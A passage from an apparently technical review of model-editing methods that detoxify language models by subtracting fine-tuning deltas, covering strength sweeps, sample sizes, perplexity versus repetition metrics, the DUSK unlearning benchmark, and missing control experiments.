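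In Llama, probe directions from different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, though they were more similar near the output. In the layer that Atil and colleagues examined closely, the direction was spread across many dimensions. Editing one or two layers left toxicity near its original level. Editing three or more usually reduced it further, but the effect depended on which layers they chose.

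Toxicity therefore seems partly separable from general skill, but spread across layers. A probe can find it in the hidden state, but this shows only that a direction predicts toxicity, and the same direction may carry other information. The spread is more of a problem for the splitting step than for subtraction, since a toxic delta usually covers every layer. If a method misclassifies toxicity as general skill in a few layers, the toxicity left there may partly offset its removal from the others.

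### Checks to run before editing

The angle between the reference and toxic deltas is the cheapest thing to compute. For each adapted matrix, take the sum of the products of matching entries and divide by the two deltas' lengths. With LoRA, that sum needs only small matrices:

$$\langle B^+A^+,\, B^-A^- \rangle = \mathrm{tr}\big[(B^{+\top}B^-)(A^-A^{+\top})\big]$$

The cosine is easier to interpret alongside a second reference trained on different clean comments from the same site. If the two clean deltas have a cosine of 0.5 in some layer, a clean–toxic cosine of 0.4 would suggest that most of what comment training reliably teaches is shared, and that negation would reverse it. A clean–toxic cosine of 0.05 would suggest little overlap in that layer. But if the two clean deltas also have a cosine of only 0.05, we can't use the cosine to distinguish shared skill from random variation. Even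 with this comparison, a low cosine doesn't show that the deltas act independently.

One test of Ethos is to measure how the entries of $S$ are spread. The test computes what share of the toxic delta's squared length lies in entries below the threshold, then repeats the calculation with random rotations in place of $U$ and $V$. This comparison is needed because a low-rank delta tends to have many small entries and a few large ones in almost any basis. If the model's singular vectors give no sharper a contrast than random rotations do, they aren't helping. The clean delta should be tested too, since a similar pattern there would mean that large entries are a sign of fine-tuning in general. Even a sharp contrast found only in the toxic delta wouldn't show that the large entries hold toxicity rather than, say, the prompt format.

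The most useful check is to subtract the toxic delta from the model that will receive the edit at very small strengths ($\lambda$ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), and measure the KL divergence from the unedited model's next-token predictions separately for toxic comments and for harmless ones on the same topics. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of $\lambda$, so each doubling should roughly quadruple it. If it grows much faster, the small-step approximation is already failing.

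If the edit changes predictions on harmless comments as much as on toxic ones, the delta isn't very specific to toxicity. Divergence doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, so it helps to check the loss on harmless comments as well. A good result at strength 0.1 doesn't guarantee one at 0.6, and a test confined to small strengths could easily have missed the damage to OPT-1.3B.

The same measurements can also test the split, by comparing the whole toxic delta with the part that Ext-Sub or Ethos would subtract. For a fair comparison, the strengths are adjusted so that both change predictions on toxic comments equally. If the extracted part then changes predictions on harmless comments less than the whole delta does, the method has at least partly separated toxicity from general skill. If both change those predictions equally, the split has probably done no more than a lower $\lambda$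 would.

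## Setting the strength and checking what was preserved

The fairest way to compare two edits is to adjust each until both leave the same amount of toxicity, then see which model keeps more of its general language skill. Most published comparisons instead hold the strength $\lambda$ fixed or show each method at its own best setting. Several also count toxic texts in samples too small to tell the methods apart, or measure skill with tests that could miss damage to the language skills that toxic and clean comments share.

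### Why equal λ misleads

At the same $\lambda$, the methods subtract different amounts. Ext-Sub subtracts half as much of the toxic delta as direct subtraction, and Ethos subtracts only what passes its filter. The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the length of the toxic delta. Longer training or a higher learning rate usually produces a longer delta, and subtracting half of a long delta can change the weights more than subtracting all of a short one.

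For OPT-350M at $\lambda = 0.6$, negation left 8 toxic texts out of 200 and a perplexity of 20.257, while direct subtraction left 11 and 18.312. Negation removed more toxicity but raised perplexity more, so neither method is clearly better until someone tests direct subtraction at a higher $\lambda$ and checks its perplexity. Gao and colleagues plot a range of strengths only for OPT-1.3B, where that test is less needed because direct subtraction had both lower average toxicity and lower perplexity at 0.6.

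Edits can also be compared at matched capability. For their image models, Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 strengths from 0 to 1.0 and kept the highest one that preserved at least 95% of ImageNet accuracy. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the real and random deltas both gave 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the unwanted tasks was 19.0% with the real deltas and 60.9% with the random ones. Because both edits reduced general accuracy by the same amount, the 42-point gap must come from the direction of the step.

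### How to run a sweep

1. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a test set, each with both toxic and ordinary prompts.
2. Start at $\lambda = 0$ and increase the strength until the text breaks. Ext-Sub needs a range twice as long as direct subtraction.
3. At each strength, generate text with the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit. Record toxicity, the share of broken outputs, and scores on the abilities worth keeping.
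4. Discard the strengths that produce too much broken text *before* looking at their toxicity.
5. Plot toxicity against capability, with one point per strength and one line per method.
6. Compare the lines at the same toxicity. Then choose a strength for each method and run it once on the test set.

Sweeping the strength takes no further training, since every setting uses the same two deltas. For direct subtraction, Ext-Sub and Ethos, a strength of zero gives the model with the reference delta alone, so the effect of the subtraction should be measured against that model.

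Hu and colleagues' published scores allow a crude version of the last step. With the Alpaca-GPT4 reference, direct subtraction at a strength of 0.4 had an average toxicity score of 0.135 and averaged 24.5 on the ability tests. Linear interpolation between Ext-Sub's results at 0 and 1.0 gives the same toxicity at about $\lambda = 0.76$, where the ability average would be roughly 24.3. The methods are practically tied at that level of toxicity.

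No usable setting of direct subtraction matches Ext-Sub's best toxicity score. Whether the lower toxicity is worth the loss of ability depends on what the model is for.

### Broken text can look harmless

When Ilharco and colleagues applied gradient ascent to GPT-2 Large, they ruined the model, and it produced nonsense. Its toxicity ratio was zero, but its average toxicity score was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the unedited model. Detoxify, the classifier behind both numbers, was trained on real comments, so there is no reason to expect it to rate nonsense sensibly. Neither number means much without a separate check on the text.

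Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier has "certain limitations or flaws" on abnormal text, presumably because some of direct subtraction's good scores at high $\lambda$ come from incoherent text.

The repetition limit of 20 catches loops but misses other failures. A three-word reply has no four-token sequence to repeat, and an empty or irrelevant reply may also pass. A low score doesn't indicate quality either. In the prefix-tuning experiments on TruthfulQA, the module trained to lie had a repetition score of 1.3, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary reference.

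A fixed limit also suits some models better than others, and OPT-6.7B exceeded it before any editing. It would be better to set the limit relative to the same model's repetition at $\lambda = 0$. In the prefix-tuning toxicity test, repetition was 10.9 for the reference, 12.3 after Ext-Sub and 14.8 after direct subtraction. All three are under the limit of 20, but direct subtraction raised repetition nearly three times as much as Ext-Sub did.

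In one sample instruction, Zhang and colleagues ask the model to insult someone on the internet. A polite refusal, a blank reply and a loop of harmless phrases would probably all count as non-toxic, so someone should read a few dozen replies at each candidate strength and sort them into insults, refusals, civil answers and nonsense.

### How many texts are enough?

OPT-1.3B produced two toxic texts out of 200 after direct subtraction and none after Ethos. If both models had the same underlying rate of toxic text, both toxic texts would come from the direct-subtraction model about one time in four.

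Finding none in 200 does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no toxic text is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

so a model that writes something toxic 1.5% of the time would still pass with a clean sheet one time in twenty. For two toxic texts in 200, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

Some of these questions are easy to answer with larger samples. Ilharco and colleagues scored 1,000 generations, so their drop from 4.8% to 0.8% is a drop from 48 toxic texts to 8, which is clearly not chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 720 texts per model. Detecting a difference between 1.0% and 0.5% requires about 4,700.

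The OPT texts all continue the same sentence, so they only show how often that sentence leads to abuse. Sampling more continuations of it wouldn't show whether the model is still abusive after other prompts. To find out how much the result depends on the training run, Gao and colleagues would also have to retrain both deltas with a few other seeds.

The instruction tests use 200 prompts, half of which are ordinary requests that seldom provoke abuse. Zhang and colleagues found that Alpaca-LoRA gave toxic answers to 20% of the toxic instructions, so an overall share of about 10% may come almost entirely from the toxic half. Reporting the halves separately would be clearer.

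Publishing the result for each prompt would also help, because the totals don't show how many failures the two methods share. On LLaMA-7B with Alpaca-GPT4, direct subtraction left 20 toxic responses and Ext-Sub left 12. If all 12 Ext-Sub failures were on instructions where direct subtraction also failed, Ext-Sub fixed eight responses and made no others toxic. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the methods shared only four failures, Ext-Sub fixed sixteen responses and made eight others toxic, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

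### Does direct subtraction break an instruction-tuned model?

Gao and colleagues found that direct subtraction at $\lambda = 1.0$ hardly changed Alpaca-7B's perplexity, but Hu and colleagues' example of LLaMA-7B's output at the same strength is unreadable. The models are similar in size, so one would expect similar results.

| | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
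| Pre-trained model | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
| Anti-expert in the main result | untruthful answers to the reference's instructions | toxic comments as answers |
| Learning rate | 2e-5 | 1e-4 |
| Passes through the anti-expert data | 2 | 5 |
| Evidence about text quality | repetition in generated answers | perplexity on Wikipedia text |

The training settings seem like they should have had the opposite effect. The higher learning rate and extra passes probably made the Alpaca-7B deltas larger, so subtracting them should do more damage.

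The difference in data may explain part of the gap, because an anti-expert trained on web comments should have less in common with the reference than one that answers the reference's own questions. But Hu and colleagues used the same toxic dataset in their toxicity test, and the best usable strengths for direct subtraction were low there too. They say the detoxification curves follow a similar trend to the truthfulness curves.

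The choice of measurement is a more likely explanation. To compute perplexity, the model predicts each word of a Wikipedia article given the *correct* words before it. A loop starts when a model continues from its own output, so perplexity can miss it. Wikipedia articles also don't test whether a model follows instructions or ends its turn. Hu and colleagues avoided perplexity for instruction-tuned models because of its "uncertain scope", and measured next-word accuracy on instruction data instead.

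The Alpaca-7B results suggest that perplexity is too insensitive for this check. The toxic copy of Llama2-7B gave toxic answers to 56.5% of the test instructions, yet its perplexity was 5.260, and every model in the table, toxic or clean, falls between 5.258 and 5.273. Since perplexity barely differs between an abusive model and a helpful assistant, the fact that it shows no damage from direct subtraction isn't reassuring.

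Gao and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They found comparable scores on benchmarks including HumanEval, where the model has to write working code, and a model stuck in loops would do badly at that. But their chart doesn't give the strength, and if it was $\lambda = 0.5$, the result would be compatible with a collapse at 1.0.

Running each model family through the other's measurements would settle most of this disagreement. That means computing Wikipedia perplexity for the LLaMA-7B models, using the published modules, at strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, and measuring how repetitive Alpaca-7B's replies are and how often they end on their own over the same range. If the broken LLaMA-7B model has nearly normal perplexity, the disagreement is mainly about metrics. If its perplexity is much higher, the deltas behave differently, and the next step would be to compare their lengths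 and how much each overlaps with its reference.

### Testing the shared part directly

Perplexity and general benchmarks measure skill on text unlike the toxic data. Subtraction is most likely to damage what the toxic and reference data have in common, so a good test needs data where the shared knowledge is known in advance. DUSK, a benchmark from Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), provides this for facts.

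They invented 120 professors, each with 20 attributes such as a birth year, a department and a hobby, and had GPT-4 write their profiles. The profiles went into five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, each time in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Each document also contains 12 professors who appear nowhere else.

The task is to make a model forget one of five documents. The model should forget the 12 professors found only in that document and remember the 60 it could also have learned about from the other four. For example, it should still know that one shared professor's hobby is ikebana, Japanese flower arranging, even though the forgotten document also mentions it.

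Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on all five documents, then tried nine ways of removing one. They also trained a model on only the other four documents as a standard for perfect forgetting. For their task-vector baseline, they fine-tuned the five-document model further on the unwanted document and subtracted the whole weight change at full strength. This baseline has no reference delta, so it corresponds to negation.

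| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document ↓ | Shared facts ↑ | Facts only in the other documents ↑ | General benchmarks ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five documents | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the forgotten document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| After subtraction | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

*The first three scores measure overlap with the correct answers, out of 100. The last is an average over six benchmarks.*

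Subtraction achieved about 60% of the forgetting it should have. It also cut the score for shared facts by 36 points, nearly twice the loss for facts that appeared only in the other documents, as the shared-skill account predicts.

The last column gives the most useful warning for detoxification. An edit that cut the shared-fact score by over a third barely changed scores on general benchmarks, including school maths and MMLU. Detoxification could do similar damage to whatever toxic and harmless comments have in common without changing the MMLU score.

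The subtraction still changed how familiar the forgotten text was to the model. A membership test, which tries to distinguish text a model was trained on from text it wasn't, showed the most over-forgetting with subtraction, out of nine methods. But the model could still answer some of the questions about that document. Insults might likewise test as unfamiliar to a detoxified model that can still produce them.

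The benchmark by Jeung and colleagues matches methods only roughly. They stopped each method after the first training pass that brought its score for retained-only facts below 70. Some methods overshot that threshold much more than others, so the final scores range from 50.7 to 69.6. Subtraction doesn't need such coarse steps, since its strength can take any value, but they fixed the strength at 1 and varied the number of training passes instead.

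One pair of methods happens to be close on forgetting. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retained documents scored 38.2 on the unwanted facts, and subtraction scored 35.3. The two did about equal harm to the shared facts, scoring 63.7 and 62.4, but subtraction kept more of the retained-only facts (69.1 against 63.6).

Jeung and colleagues didn't test Ext-Sub or Ethos. Both would be easy to add, using the four retained documents to compute the reference delta. If extraction works as intended, Ext-Sub should preserve more shared facts than direct subtraction at the same level of forgetting.

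DUSK concerns facts, but toxicity is a habit of expression, so adapting DUSK to detoxification would require different data. One could invent a hundred local disputes and write abusive comments about all of them, but polite comments about only half. After the edit, questions about the disputes that appear in both kinds of comments would test the shared knowledge, and a request for a forceful but civil complaint would test the shared style. Questions about the disputes that appear only in abusive comments would show how much harmless knowledge is lost when the reference doesn't cover it.

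### Controls that the papers leave out

Ext-Sub both enlarges the reference row and subtracts part of the toxic one. Four edits separate the effects of these changes, with the enlargement written as $e = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\frac{|v^-|}{|v^+|}$.

| | Nothing subtracted | Half of $\lambda$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | $v^+$ | $v^+ - \frac{\lambda}{2}v^-$ |
| Enlarged reference | $e\,v^+$ | $e\,v^+ - \frac{\lambda}{2}v^-$ (Ext-Sub) |

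**The reference alone**, which is missing from the OPT tables, would show how much of the detoxification came from learning acceptable text. That share could be large. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on comments rated below 0.2 for toxicity, without subtraction, toxic generations fell from 4.8% to 1.8%. Negation lowered them to 0.8%, so the clean fine-tune achieved three quarters of negation's reduction.

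**Testing the enlarged reference alone** would show whether the enlargement causes Ext-Sub's losses in reasoning. If Big-Bench-Hard scores fall just as far when nothing is subtracted, the cause is too much instruction tuning, and capping $e$ might fix it. If they don't fall, the cause is either the subtraction or its combination with the enlargement.

Half-strength subtraction is the fairest baseline for Ext-Sub, because it subtracts the same amount and omits only the enlargement. If it matched Ext-Sub on toxicity and text quality, the extraction would add nothing. The equivalent baseline for Ethos shrinks the whole toxic delta to the length of the filtered one before subtracting it.

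**Subtracting a random delta of equal size** tests whether the damage comes from the length of the step. For a LoRA delta, the random version should match its rank and length in every layer, unlike the full-rank control that Ilharco and colleagues used. The simplest way to make one is to multiply two random thin matrices and rescale the product.

Even a low-rank random delta is a fairly weak control. A stricter one is a delta from fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as recipes, scaled to the same length as the abuse delta. If subtracting the recipe delta damages comment-writing as much as subtracting the abuse delta does, the damage has little to do with skills that abuse and ordinary comments share.

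The four basic controls need no new training, and only the recipe delta requires another fine-tune. Each still needs its own sweep over $\lambda$, because otherwise the comparison would again be made at equal $\lambda$.

### Replications on recent models

A limited literature search found no replication of Ext-Sub on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to an outside check is the 2025 experiment by Xie and colleagues, which used a 2024 model. The search didn't cover Ethos, so someone may have repeated that work on a recent model.

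Older models remain common in this field. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which fine-tunes models on detoxified text instead of subtracting a delta, still uses GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B. Its evaluation scores toxicity separately for categories covered by the training data and categories outside it. The subtraction papers would benefit from the same check, because an edit built from Civil Comments could pass every test drawn from Civil Comments and still fail on kinds of abuse that are rare there.

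A small first replication could train a reference delta and a toxic delta on one current open-weight model with three random seeds, which would take six fine-tunes. Those deltas would be enough to run negation, direct subtraction, Ext-Sub, Ethos and the four basic controls, each over a full range of strengths. For a model of about 7 billion parameters, most of the effort would probably go into generating and reading the text.
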